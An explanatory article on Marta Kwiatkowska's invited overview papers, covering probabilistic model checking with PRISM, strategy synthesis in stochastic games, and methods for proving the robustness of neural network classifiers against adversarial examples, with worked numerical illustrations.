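# Marta Kwiatkowska's invited overview papers on quantitative verification and deep learning safety

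## Background: model checking, neural networks and the invited papers

Marta Kwiatkowska is Professor of Computing Systems at the University of Oxford and a Fellow of the Royal Society. Her field is formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. The Royal Society's *Professor Marta Kwiatkowska FRS* credits her with fundamental contributions to the checking of probabilistic systems and says she now works on the safety of automated decisions in artificial intelligence. She led the development of PRISM, a program she created with Gethin Norman and David Parker to analyse mathematical models of systems with random behaviour. According to *PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2024), the slides for a talk about an award the tool received, work began at Birmingham in 1998 and the first public release was in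 2001. By 2024 their bibliography listed more than 850 papers related to PRISM.

Conference organisers often ask an established researcher to give a keynote lecture, and the proceedings then carry a short text by the speaker. An invited paper of this kind surveys existing work and sets priorities for the field. It reports no new experiment, so the evidence for what it asserts lies in the works it cites, and a good many of those tend to be the speaker's own (Kwiatkowska is an author of nine of the 21 references in her 2019 paper). Five of her overviews trace her path from pacemakers and cars to neural networks:

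- Kwiatkowska (2016), *Advances and Challenges of Quantitative Verification and Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*: five pages for a workshop in Vienna on the security of cyber-physical systems, which are devices whose software senses and controls a physical process.
- Kwiatkowska (2019), *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*: five pages for CONCUR, the International Conference on Concurrency Theory, in Amsterdam.
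- *Safety and robustness for deep learning with provable guarantees* (2020): three pages for ASE, the International Conference on Automated Software Engineering.
- Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), *When to Trust AI*: 13 pages, written with her Oxford colleague Xiyue Zhang for FedCSIS, a computer science conference in Warsaw.
- Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), *Probabilistic Model Checking*: an essay for a volume in honour of the computer scientist Christel Baier, and so the only one of the five without a talk behind it.

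Each printed text records one version of a lecture that Kwiatkowska gave repeatedly. The list of talks on the University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska* page gives the title of the 2020 paper for six events between August 2019 and February 2022. It also shows that her subject changed in July 2017, when she gave her first keynote on neural networks, at CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification.

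### Model checking

Model checking automatically decides whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property. The model consists of states, the configurations the system can be in, and transitions, the possible steps between them. An engineer writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example of a property: two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, must never obtain the same lock at once.

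Suppose each of the two threads can be idle, waiting or holding the lock, which gives nine combinations. The model checker starts from the initial combination, follows every transition and records each combination it reaches. If it never reaches the one in which both threads hold the lock, the property is true of the model for runs of any length, which no finite number of trial runs could establish. If it does reach that combination, the path to it is a counterexample that a programmer can replay to find the fault.

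When parts fail at random, some failure is nearly always possible, so a yes-or-no answer is less useful than knowing how likely failure is. Quantitative verification is model checking that computes numbers, such as the probability of a failure or an expected cost. A typical requirement, from the slides *Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2016), is that an airbag deploys within 20 milliseconds of the trigger with probability at least 0.999.

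The simplest model for such questions is a discrete-time Markov chain, in which every transition carries a probability and the probabilities of the transitions out of any state add up to 1. As an illustration, with invented numbers, take a device that sends a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, needs a retry with probability 0.08 and crashes the device for good with probability 0.02. The chain has three states: trying, delivered and crashed. The requirement is that the message eventually arrives with probability at least 0.99. In the notation that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in their textbook chapter *Probabilistic Model Checking*, set out, this is

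P≥0.99 [ F delivered ]

where F stands for "eventually". Replacing "≥0.99" with "=?" asks for the probability itself.

Let x be the probability of reaching "delivered" from "trying". The next attempt may deliver the message at once. It may also put the device back where it was, with the same chance x as before, or crash it, after which nothing arrives. Hence

x = 0.90 + 0.08x + 0.02 × 0

which gives 0.92x = 0.90 and x = 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. The requirement fails.

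The calculation also shows that crashes account for the entire 2.2% chance of non-delivery. Two attempts already bring the probability of delivery to 0.972 and three bring it to 0.9778, so allowing more attempts would gain almost nothing. If the retry probability stays at 0.08, the crash probability has to fall from 0.02 to 0.0092 before the device passes. Expected costs follow from equations of the same form. For example, the expected number of attempts e satisfies e = 1 + 0.08e, so e is about 1.09. The PRISM lecture course has a similar toy protocol, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, but there a failed transmission restarts the protocol. Its message therefore eventually gets through with probability 1, a difference that the three probabilities alone do not reveal.

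Larger models produce one equation per state, and the textbook chapter recommends solving these equations with numerical methods that approach the solution in repeated steps. For the phase in which two Bluetooth devices find each other, Kwiatkowska and colleagues report an analysis of 32 Markov chains with over 30 billion states each. The analysis covered about 17 billion starting configurations and found that the worst-case expected discovery time is at most 5.17 seconds. PRISM could store chains of this size because their highly regular structure allows a compressed representation.

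All such results are about the model. If the real device crashes on 3% of attempts, the figure of 0.978 is wrong, and the calculation will not show the error.

### Neural networks and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ that maps an input to a score for each of m classes. If the input is a photograph, n is the number of pixel values. The network chooses the class with the highest score. The function is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. This nonlinear function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled examples.

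Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two scores, y₁ and y₂:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

For the input (1, 0.5), the first layer gives 1.5 and 0.5, the second gives 3 and 0, and the scores are 3 and −6, so the network's output is the first class. An image classifier does the same kind of arithmetic with far more numbers.

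Networks of this sort can be very accurate on ordinary data and still misclassify adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that a network first classified correctly but misclassifies after a small change, perhaps one too small for a person to notice. In the 2019 paper, Kwiatkowska illustrates this with dashboard camera images from a 2018 study she wrote with Matthew Wicker and Xiaowei Huang. In one of them, changing a single pixel makes the network classify a red traffic light as green with 90% confidence. She concedes that the case is somewhat artificial, since a real car's controller would also use other sensors. Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention a less artificial case, in which modern cars misread a traffic sign after someone had altered the digit 3 on it.

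The traffic light was not a rare accident either. Kwiatkowska (2023), in *When to trust AI*, the slides for the Warsaw keynote, reports that the same search method reduced a network's accuracy on such images from 95% to 0%. The search changed three pixels per image on average and took about 0.3 seconds. High accuracy on images as the camera took them is evidently a poor guide to accuracy on images that somebody has deliberately altered.

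### Local robustness and the limits of testing

The property that rules out adversarial examples near a given input is local robustness: the network gives the same classification to every input within a set distance of that input. For an input x with correct label y and a distance ε, Kwiatkowska and Zhang define it as

for all x′ ∈ Bₚ(x, ε): arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y

Bₚ(x, ε) is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, fᵢ(x′) is the score of class i, and "arg max" picks the class with the highest score. The subscript p specifies how distance is measured. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single coordinate, so ε = 0.01 allows every pixel to shift by up to 0.01 at the same time. Some of Kwiatkowska's other texts use a weaker definition, which requires only that the decision stay the same as at x, whether or not it is correct. The two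 definitions differ only when the network misclassifies x, because the weaker one still counts the network as robust if it gives the same wrong answer throughout Bₚ(x, ε).

Testing can refute this property by finding a single misclassified x′, but it cannot prove it, because the set Bₚ(x, ε) contains infinitely many points and each test covers only one. Stored images have finitely many possible pixel values, but that still leaves too many images to test. Even for a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel stay as it is or move one step up or down gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10³⁷⁴.

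Random sampling supports a weaker claim than local robustness. If a network classifies a million random points around x correctly, one can be 95% confident that it misclassifies fewer than about three in a million. Local robustness requires that it misclassify none, and an attacker does not choose points at random. A deliberate search for adversarial examples is a harder test, but Kwiatkowska points out that a heuristic search that finds none does not guarantee that none exist. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) treat accuracy figures like conventional software tests, as measurements with no formal guarantee.

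A proof covers all the points at once, which no amount of sampling can do. In the small network above, z₃ and z₄ are outputs of ReLU, so they are never negative. Therefore y₁ is at least zero and y₂ is at most zero for every possible input, and the second class can never outscore the first. Such a short proof is not available for networks of practical size, and the papers of 2019 and 2020 are largely about algorithms that find proofs where a person cannot.

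### Why networks are harder than hand-built models

Even the specification is a problem for neural networks. The designer of a lock can write its requirement in one line of logic, but nobody can specify in the same way which arrays of pixel values show a red light, which is largely why networks are trained for such tasks. Local robustness avoids this difficulty by requiring only that similar inputs receive the same class, but "similar" must then be defined precisely. Kwiatkowska says that the measure of similarity ought to suit the problem, and that in practice researchers use the distances described above as a rough proxy. These distances can differ greatly from human perception. If a camera moves by one pixel, a person sees the same picture, but the values along every sharp edge change a great deal, and the new image may lie far outside the set that a robustness proof covers. The proof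 is still valid, but its practical value depends on whether ε and p describe the disturbances that the system will actually meet.

In the message example, each state has a meaning and each number is an estimate of something, so when the requirement fails it is clear what to repair. The individual weights of a trained network have no such meaning. Kwiatkowska describes making a network as programming by pattern matching instead of logic. She concludes that a corner case in a network is an example missing from the training data, whereas in ordinary software it is a condition the programmer overlooked. A reviewer can look for overlooked conditions by reading the code, but there is no comparable text to read for missing examples.

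Large models of both kinds are hard to analyse, but for different reasons. A Markov chain, like those in the Bluetooth example, is large because it has many states, and regularity among them often allows compression. In a ReLU network, the difficulty comes from the nonlinear functions. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and if we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network becomes a linear function that is easy to analyse. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ such cases. For 300 ReLUs, a tiny network by present standards, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases cannot occur for inputs close to a given x, and much of the field's progress has come from finding ways to rule out many of them at once.

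## 2016: quantitative verification for cyber-physical systems

Kwiatkowska begins the April 2016 workshop paper by saying that the number of cyber-physical systems on the market has grown, and so have device recalls and remote hacking attacks. She cites the US Food and Drug Administration's recall list and a magazine report about researchers who took control of a driverless car. She gives no figures, and more devices would mean more recalls even if each device were as safe as before. But her argument depends only on the fact that faulty products reach the market in fields where a fault can kill. She proposes that engineers model the software together with its surroundings and check that model as part of the design.

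Kwiatkowska asks for synthesis as well as verification. Synthesis means constructing a controller, a parameter value or a model that satisfies a specification, instead of checking an existing one. She writes that autonomy "forces us to look beyond verification" because a self-driving car, for example, makes decisions without a person, so its designers need a rule for making them.

Her sample requirements illustrate the difficulty. A self-driving car should have a strategy for crossing a junction safely, whatever other road users do. A wearable device should have a tolerably low probability of missing a dangerous glucose level, assuming the dynamics stay within specified bounds. A car that shares control with a person should have a tolerably low probability of causing an accident, assuming the driver is attentive. A plain Markov chain is not enough for any of these, because the model must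 include opponents at the junction, continuous change for the glucose monitor and the driver's behaviour for the shared car.

### Computing a value and extracting a strategy

A Markov chain involves no choices, but in each state of a Markov decision process, the controller picks one of the available actions, which determines the probabilities of the possible next states. A strategy is a rule for picking these actions, and choosing a strategy turns the model back into a Markov chain.

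Suppose the message-sending device from the background section, which delivers with probability 0.978 against a requirement of 0.99, also has a slow mode. A slow attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, needs a retry with probability 0.045 and crashes the device with probability 0.005. Before each attempt the controller chooses a mode, so the best achievable probability of delivery, x, satisfies

x = max(0.90 + 0.08x, 0.95 + 0.045x)

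Value iteration solves such equations by starting from x = 0 and repeatedly substituting the latest value into the right-hand side. Here it gives 0.95, 0.9928, 0.9947 and so on, converging to 0.95/0.955, or about 0.995. At x = 0.995 the fast mode's expression equals only 0.980, so the controller's strategy is to pick the slow mode every time, and the device passes.

Verification of the same model gives the opposite answer because it requires every strategy to satisfy the property, whereas synthesis requires only one. The strategy of always using the fast mode does not satisfy P≥0.99 [ F delivered ], so by Kwiatkowska and colleagues' definition the Markov decision process does not satisfy it either.

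For a simple "eventually" property, the best action depends only on the current state. With a deadline, it can also depend on how many moves are left. In a toy example by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot has three moves to reach a goal, and in one square it should go east if it arrives after one move but west if it arrives after two. Its controller therefore needs memory to count the moves.

In parameter synthesis, the unknown is a number rather than an action, as in the earlier calculation that the fast mode passes once its crash probability falls to 0.0092. With one unknown this takes a line of algebra, but with several the formulas become unwieldy. Some tools instead divide the range of possible values into regions, compute bounds for each, and subdivide the regions that remain undecided. Kwiatkowska cites, for example, the use of parameter synthesis to find the best repair rates for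 the Google file system.

### Opponents

A stochastic game extends a Markov decision process by giving different states to different players. Suppose somebody can jam the device's signal after seeing which mode it uses. Jamming changes the fast mode's probabilities of success, retry and crash to 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03, and those of the slow mode, whose long transmissions are easier to hit, to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The controller maximises and the jammer minimises:

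x = max( min(0.90 + 0.08x, 0.85 + 0.12x), min(0.95 + 0.045x, 0.80 + 0.15x) )

The solution is 0.85/0.88, or about 0.966, and the controller now does better with the fast mode. The slow mode, which is best when nobody interferes, guarantees only 0.941.

The junction requirement has this form, with other road users in the role of the jammer. The form is very cautious, because a car that must be safe against drivers who are trying to hit it may have no safe way across any junction. The result therefore depends heavily on how much freedom the modeller gives the opponent. Games are also harder to solve than Markov decision processes. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for basic properties of Markov decision processes, but *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016), a longer invited paper from the same year, reports that none was known for the corresponding game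 problems. In practice, value iteration approximates the answer.

Her group's tool for these models is PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM. One of its early uses was to check a protocol by which households on a local electricity grid decide when to run their appliances. *Model checking and strategy synthesis for mobile autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, 2016), the slides for a lecture at the University of Maryland that October, reports that earlier analysts had relied on simulation and assumed that no household was selfish. The game model, which allowed households to cheat, exposed a weakness in the protocol, and the researchers fixed it by making cheating unattractive.

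### Several objectives at once

Real controllers have conflicting aims. If a fast attempt takes one second and a slow one three, then without a jammer the fast mode finishes in 1.09 seconds on average and the slow mode in 3.14, but only the slow mode meets the requirement of 0.99. A controller that randomly picks one mode at the start and keeps to it, choosing the slow mode with probability of about 0.71, meets the requirement exactly and averages 2.55 seconds. Without random choice, the controller would have to make its first attempt in the slow mode to meet the requirement, and would average at least 3.05 seconds.

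Such combinations, where improving one objective must worsen another, form the Pareto curve, from which a designer can choose. However, whenever the coin selects the fast mode, the message has only a 0.978 chance of arriving, which the averages don't show.

Kwiatkowska cites a case study about driving for trade-offs in games. In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues used OpenStreetMap data for English villages to model each road segment as a small game. Chance determines which hazards are possible on the segment (at most two of pedestrian, traffic jam and obstacle), with probabilities that rise with its length. The environment then selects one, and the car reacts. When it meets a pedestrian, the car has an accident with probability 0.01 if it brakes, 0.03 if it changes lane and 0.04 if it honks. If it avoids an accident, it chooses the next road.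 The game for Charlton-on-Otmoor has 43 road segments and 501 states, and the game for Islip has 125 segments and 1,527 states.

Chen and colleagues asked for a controller that reaches the destination and avoids accidents, each with probability at least 0.7, and collects an expected road-quality score of at least 6.0. Their algorithm is value iteration with sets in place of numbers. For every state, it computes the set of achievable triples of these three values. Where the car moves, it pools the triples of the possible next states and adds all mixtures of them, since the car may choose at random. Where the environment moves, it keeps only the triples achievable in every next state, and where the next state is random, it takes a weighted sum. The number of corners of these sets can grow exponentially, so the program rounds the corners down, which ensures that every triple it keeps is achievable.

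It found strategies for both villages. In Islip the car sometimes took roads that do not lead towards its destination. Chen and colleagues explain that the strategy balances three objectives and is not absolutely required to reach the destination. The route is correct because the specification has no term for directness, and a designer would notice the omission only by looking at the map. The accident probabilities are parameters of a prototype, and a threshold of 0.7 would allow an accident on three trips in ten. The study demonstrates the method on real road layouts but is not evidence about the safety of a real car.

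### Dividing a system into parts

Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states, and every further component multiplies the number. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids building the joint model. Suppose that a power supply, analysed alone, stays on with probability at least 0.999. Suppose also that, in any surroundings where the power is that reliable, a transmitter loses no message with probability at least 0.99. Then the two together lose no message with probability at least 0.99. Checking the statement about the transmitter is a multi-objective problem. The model checker looks for a strategy that satisfies the assumption about power but violates the guarantee, and if there is none, the statement is true.

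Basset, Kwiatkowska and Wiltsche (2017), in *Compositional Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives*, give the full version of this method for controllers. They synthesise a strategy for each component separately, treating the other components as opponents except where an assumption restricts them, and prove that the local strategies together achieve the global specification. This keeps the models smaller, but Kwiatkowska acknowledges that the controllers are less expressive, because each bases its decisions on its own component alone. The limitation matters little for an aircraft's electrical network, one of the paper's applications, because engineers physically separate the network's parts for reliability and communication between them is already limited. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2016), in *PRISM-games 2.0*, made both multi-objective and compositional synthesis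 available in the tool.

The April paper briefly describes the other advances. Researchers had found ways to shrink models by merging equivalent or similar states, and had built software that repeats its own verification while running so that it can adapt when its workload changes. They had also modelled drones whose human operators grow tired. Kwiatkowska's group combined a model of pacemaker software with a model of the heart, checked that the heart rate stays between 60 and 100 beats a minute, and searched for timing settings that use the least energy.

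### The seven challenges

Kwiatkowska ends with seven problems that keep these results from applying to cyber-physical systems "in full generality". She gives each only a few sentences, and the obstacles are often clearer in longer related works.

The first item on her list is model expressiveness. A glucose monitor needs a hybrid model, which combines the discrete steps of software with differential equations for the body, and the model must also account for chance. Verifying hybrid models is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. Existing tools therefore restrict the equations or divide continuous quantities into levels. The second approach soon requires a lot of computation, because ten quantities with 100 levels each give 10²⁰ states.

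Partial information would be a problem even if every model were finite. The strategies above assume that the controller sees the complete state, but a car's controller cannot see a pedestrian behind a parked van and has to act on what is likely given its observations so far. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that key problems for Markov decision processes with partial information are also undecidable.

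Her point about learning models from data concerns the source of a model's probabilities. Suppose the slow mode's crash probability of 0.005 is an estimate from five crashes in 1,000 trials. At the 95% confidence level, those trials are also compatible with a crash probability of 0.0116, in which case the device would deliver with probability 0.988 and fail its requirement. More trials would show whether this device meets the requirement. A system whose surroundings keep changing cannot rely on more trials, because it must learn a new model and analyse it while it operates.

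Kwiatkowska writes that synthesising a whole model from a specification had received little attention. A controller selects from actions that are already listed, and parameter synthesis finds numbers for a model whose structure is already fixed. Without that structure, the space of candidate models has no obvious limit. She suggests that an engineer supply a template with gaps and that parameter synthesis fill them.

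Scalability is the oldest of the problems, and it is severe for games with several objectives. Chen, Forejt and colleagues proved in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* that finding a winning strategy is PSPACE-hard, which makes an efficient general algorithm very unlikely, and that the problem is undecidable if the strategy may not use randomness. Good abstractions can still make models much smaller. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report a study of a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses, in which an abstract model with 881 states gave upper and lower bounds on a probability for which the full model needed 838,905 states. Assume-guarantee reasoning could help further, but it did not yet cover hybrid models, and suitable assumptions were hard to find automatically.

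Social interactions are hard to model for a different reason. No design document specifies how people behave. A modeller can represent an operator's fatigue as a rising probability of error, but trust is harder to represent because it depends on what a person believes about the machine. Kwiatkowska asks for models of such cognitive processes but does not propose one.

Certification, the last item, here has its usual industrial meaning of approving a product through a quality assurance process. She says only that the process needs techniques and tools for evaluating safety and dependability. An assessor would also need evidence that the model matches the device. In her later papers on neural networks, certification means proving a property of one network's decision.

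In the April paper, Kwiatkowska treats machine learning as an aid to verification and a source of models. Learning algorithms can direct the analysis of a large Markov decision process towards the states that matter, with guarantees on accuracy, and the probabilities can be estimated from data. Self-driving cars are among her main examples, but verifying a neural network is not among the seven challenges. In the longer paper on games, she mentions perception, but as an example of data-driven behaviour that verification should incorporate. She goes further in the Maryland slides, where she lists failed object detection among the things that can go wrong in a car, says that machine learning software offers no guarantees, and includes "can we verify perception software?" among the open questions.

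## 2019 and 2020: provable guarantees for deep neural networks

In October 2016, the month of the Maryland lecture, Kwiatkowska and three Oxford colleagues posted *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang et al., 2016), a first answer to her question about perception software. Their method deals with the missing specification by judging one decision at a time. A user supplies an image, a region around it in which every image should have the same class, and a family of manipulations, such as scratches or a different camera angle. The decision is safe if no manipulation within the region changes the class.

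The region may contain infinitely many points, so the method searches a grid of small steps. This covers the region only if the grid misses no change of class between neighbouring points, which Huang and colleagues have to assume. The assumption is reasonable for stored images, where a step can be a single grey level, but they concede that an exhaustive search in unit steps is impractical. Their program, DLV, therefore carries the region through the network and refines the search layer by layer.

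The work became the invited paper for Kwiatkowska's 2017 keynote at CAV. By 2019 there was enough research for her to sort it into heuristic search, automated verification and probabilistic verification in her CONCUR paper.

### Heuristic search

A heuristic search treats finding an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. It may look for the closest misclassified image, or follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels most weaken the correct classification. The search that produced the traffic-light images instead uses a standard algorithm called SIFT to pick out distinctive features of the picture, then alters pixels within them. It comes from *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which Kwiatkowska wrote with Wicker and Huang.

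Kwiatkowska prints three of the resulting images, each with one changed pixel. One is the red light misread as green, and the other two are green lights that the network classifies as red, with 56% and 76% confidence. Misreading red as green is the more dangerous error, because a car that drives through a red light can kill someone. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for this error. From a sample of 1,000 images, they took the 500 that the network did not already classify as green. They made the network classify all 500 as green by changing an average of 3.23 of the 37,632 input values.

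In slides for a September 2019 talk in Cambridge, Kwiatkowska reports an attack on a network that classifies three-dimensional point clouds, which laser scanners produce, rather than camera images. Deleting 6.5% of the occupied input space, chosen for its importance to the decision, reduced accuracy to zero. She also warns against concentrating on digital attacks, because real signs can be hard to read for physical reasons.

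The 2017 paper concludes that its search found many instabilities and no safe network, but a search that leaves part of the region unexplored cannot prove a network safe.

### Constraint solving

A constraint solver treats the network as a set of equations, adds the statement that the property is false, and looks for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property is true. Simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can handle every part of a ReLU network except the ReLUs.

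*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm to handle ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The algorithm allows these variables to violate the ReLU function temporarily and repairs the violations as it adjusts the other variables. It only occasionally has to split a ReLU into its two cases.

Their running example is a network with one input and two ReLUs that always returns its input, computed as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 and we want to prove that the output is never negative. Two ReLUs give up to four cases. In this range x is never negative, so the first ReLU outputs x, and −x is never positive, so the second outputs zero. Only one case remains, in which the output is x and therefore never negative. Similar bounds let the solver discard many of the ReLUs in a larger network.

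Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Engineers can write down such a requirement because the inputs are speeds and courses, not pixels.

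The networks Reluplex could verify were still much smaller than image classifiers. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the approach to verify convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

Kwiatkowska also mentions abstract interpretation, which computes for each layer a set containing all the values the layer can produce. If the final set contains no wrong decision, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the network may still be safe, because the set can include values the network never produces. The method can therefore prove that a network is safe but, as Wu and colleagues point out, cannot prove that it is unsafe.

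### The Lipschitz argument

Kwiatkowska's group used an approach that does not depend on the number of neurons. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) shows that all the common types of layer, including several that the constraint solvers of the time could not handle, have such a constant.

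As an illustration, with invented numbers, take an input for which the correct class leads every other class by 0.6, and suppose that this margin has a Lipschitz constant of 2. At distance r from the input, the margin is at least

0.6 − 2r

which is positive whenever r is below 0.3. A single evaluation of the network has therefore proved that there is no adversarial example within 0.3.

If the input has only one dimension, two more evaluations extend the proof. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 at the points 0.5 to the left and right of the original input. The lead at each point rules out adversarial examples within 0.25 of that point. The three intervals overlap, so the proof now covers all inputs less than 0.75 away from the original.

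For an image of 784 pixels, three points per axis become 3⁷⁸⁴ points, which is too many to check, as it was for testing. The spacing needed also depends on how distance is measured. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, a grid with a spacing of 0.5 leaves no input more than 0.25 from a grid point, however many dimensions there are. With straight-line distance, the corresponding figure in Wu and colleagues' formula grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For 784 pixels it is 28 times as large, or 7, so the grid would have to be 28 times finer along every axis to bring it back to 0.25.

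A valid Lipschitz constant for a whole network is easy to obtain by multiplying the constants of its layers, but it may be too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, so a margin of 0.6 guarantees safety only up to a distance of about 0.0006.

### Computing the range of outputs

Ruan and colleagues use the Lipschitz argument to compute the smallest and largest values that an output takes over a set of inputs. When only one input dimension varies, their algorithm draws lines sloping down on both sides of each evaluated point, with a steepness equal to the Lipschitz constant. The lines form a saw-tooth that never rises above the true function. The algorithm evaluates the function where the saw-tooth is lowest, redraws the lines and repeats.

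In the illustration, the lines from the margins at points 0 and 0.5 meet at 0.275, at a height of 0.05. The smallest margin between these two points is therefore at least 0.05, and at most 0.5, the lower of the two margins already found. Suppose the margin at 0.275 is 0.45. The lowest points of the new saw-tooth are at a height of 0.25, so the smallest margin is between 0.25 and 0.45, and one evaluation has reduced the width of the range from 0.45 to 0.20.

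For several inputs, the algorithm nests these searches, so each evaluation in the outer search requires a whole inner search. The problem is still NP-complete, but its difficulty now depends on how many inputs may change. In a comparison on networks with two inputs, the group's program, DeepGO, took 1.0 second for a network of 200 neurons, while Reluplex took almost 14 minutes. For a network of 500 neurons, DeepGO took 6.8 seconds and Reluplex ran out of time. Two inputs are close to the best case for DeepGO, because its running time depends on the number of inputs.

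For images of 14 by 14 pixels, Ruan and colleagues let only a patch of eight pixels vary. The network was originally 99.95% confident in its classification of one picture of a zero, and no setting of the eight pixels could reduce that confidence below 74.36%. The other nine digits could then share at most 25.64%, so the decision is safe as long as the other 188 pixels don't change. Another network's decision, on a picture of a nine, was not safe, because changes to one patch reduced its confidence in the correct digit to 1.8%.

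These guarantees need a valid Lipschitz constant. To make the algorithm faster, Ruan and colleagues also propose estimating the constant during the run as the steepest slope so far multiplied by a factor greater than 1. In the illustration, the steepest slope between neighbouring points is 0.15/0.275, or about 0.55. A factor of 1.5 would give 0.82, far below the true constant of 2, so the saw-tooth could pass above a narrow dip where the class changes. They argue that the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit, but a real run stops after finitely many steps. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same rule. A result that relies on this rule is an estimate, not a proof, unless separate evidence shows that the constant was large enough.

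### The maximal safe radius

Checking local robustness requires choosing a distance in advance. The maximal safe radius is the largest distance from a given input within which no adversarial example exists, so it measures how robust a decision is. The distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on this radius, and any distance for which local robustness has been proved is a lower bound.

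Wu and colleagues compute both bounds with a game. One player selects a feature of the image, and the other raises or lowers a pixel value in that feature by a fixed step. Unlike the controller and the jammer in the 2016 models, these players cooperate to cause a misclassification with the smallest possible total change. If the closest misclassification they can reach is at distance D and the grid is fine enough for the Lipschitz argument to apply, the true radius is at most D and at least D minus half the diameter of a grid cell.

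Solving the game exactly is infeasible, because its tree has roughly 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, nodes even for small images. Two partial searches therefore tighten the upper and lower bounds instead. Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, tries random sequences of moves, favours the promising ones, and lowers the upper bound each time it finds a closer adversarial example. A* search explores images in order of their estimated distance to a misclassification. The estimate, which is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, is never too high. A* raises the lower bound each time it finishes a level of the tree.

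For a handwritten 4, the searches established that the network is safe up to a straight-line distance of 0.012 and that an adversarial example exists at 2.84, more than 200 times as far. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.012 allows one pixel to change by about three of 255 grey levels, while turning eight pixels from black to white gives a distance of 2.83. In theory, the two bounds are guaranteed to meet with enough computation. But a single step of A* can take hours once the tree is large, and for a fixed number of steps the gap widened as Wu and colleagues let more pixels vary. On this evidence, a user would have to settle for a very wide interval.

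If the player who selects the features tries to prevent a misclassification, the same game can show whether any feature is robust. Wu and colleagues divided a picture of a ship into ten features. At distances above 1.75, changing any single feature could produce an adversarial example, while at 0.48 at least one feature was still robust. A developer can use this to see which parts of an image a decision depends on too heavily.

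An anytime algorithm can stop at any point and still return valid bounds, which tighten if it runs longer. This suits engineers with limited computing resources. In the abstract of *Safety and robustness for deep learning with provable guarantees*, her 2020 keynote for software engineers, Kwiatkowska says the field's techniques commonly aim to approximate the reachable outputs from below and above "in anytime manner, with provable guarantees". She lists Bayesian methods alongside games and global optimisation. In her FedCSIS slides (2023), she adds that the maximal safe radius also applies to videos.

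### Bayesian neural networks

All the methods so far analyse a network with fixed weights, although many other weights may fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Training starts from a broad distribution and narrows it to the weights that the data make plausible. The remaining spread indicates how uncertain the network is, which Kwiatkowska considers important for safety-critical uses.

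In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) estimate the probability that a Bayesian neural network is robust around a given input. They draw one set of weights from the network's distribution over weights, which yields an ordinary network, and use the method of Ruan and colleagues to check it over the whole region around the input. They repeat this with new weights and use the share of networks that pass as the estimate. Only the weights are sampled, and each check still looks for the worst input in the region, so it does not miss an adversarial example merely because the example is rare.

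The number of samples follows from a standard formula. For the estimate to be within θ of the true probability, except with a chance of at most γ, it is enough to take

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Cardelli and colleagues set both θ and γ to 0.075, which gives 292 samples. If 263 of 292 networks passed, for example, the estimate would be 0.90, and the true probability would lie between about 0.83 and 0.98 with 92.5% confidence. With a sharper formula, sampling stops after at most 181 networks if the probability is clearly above 0.9, and after at most 171 if it is clearly below 0.1. Stopping early saves computation because every sample requires a complete verification. Under the standard formula, halving the error to 0.0375 would take 1,168 samples.

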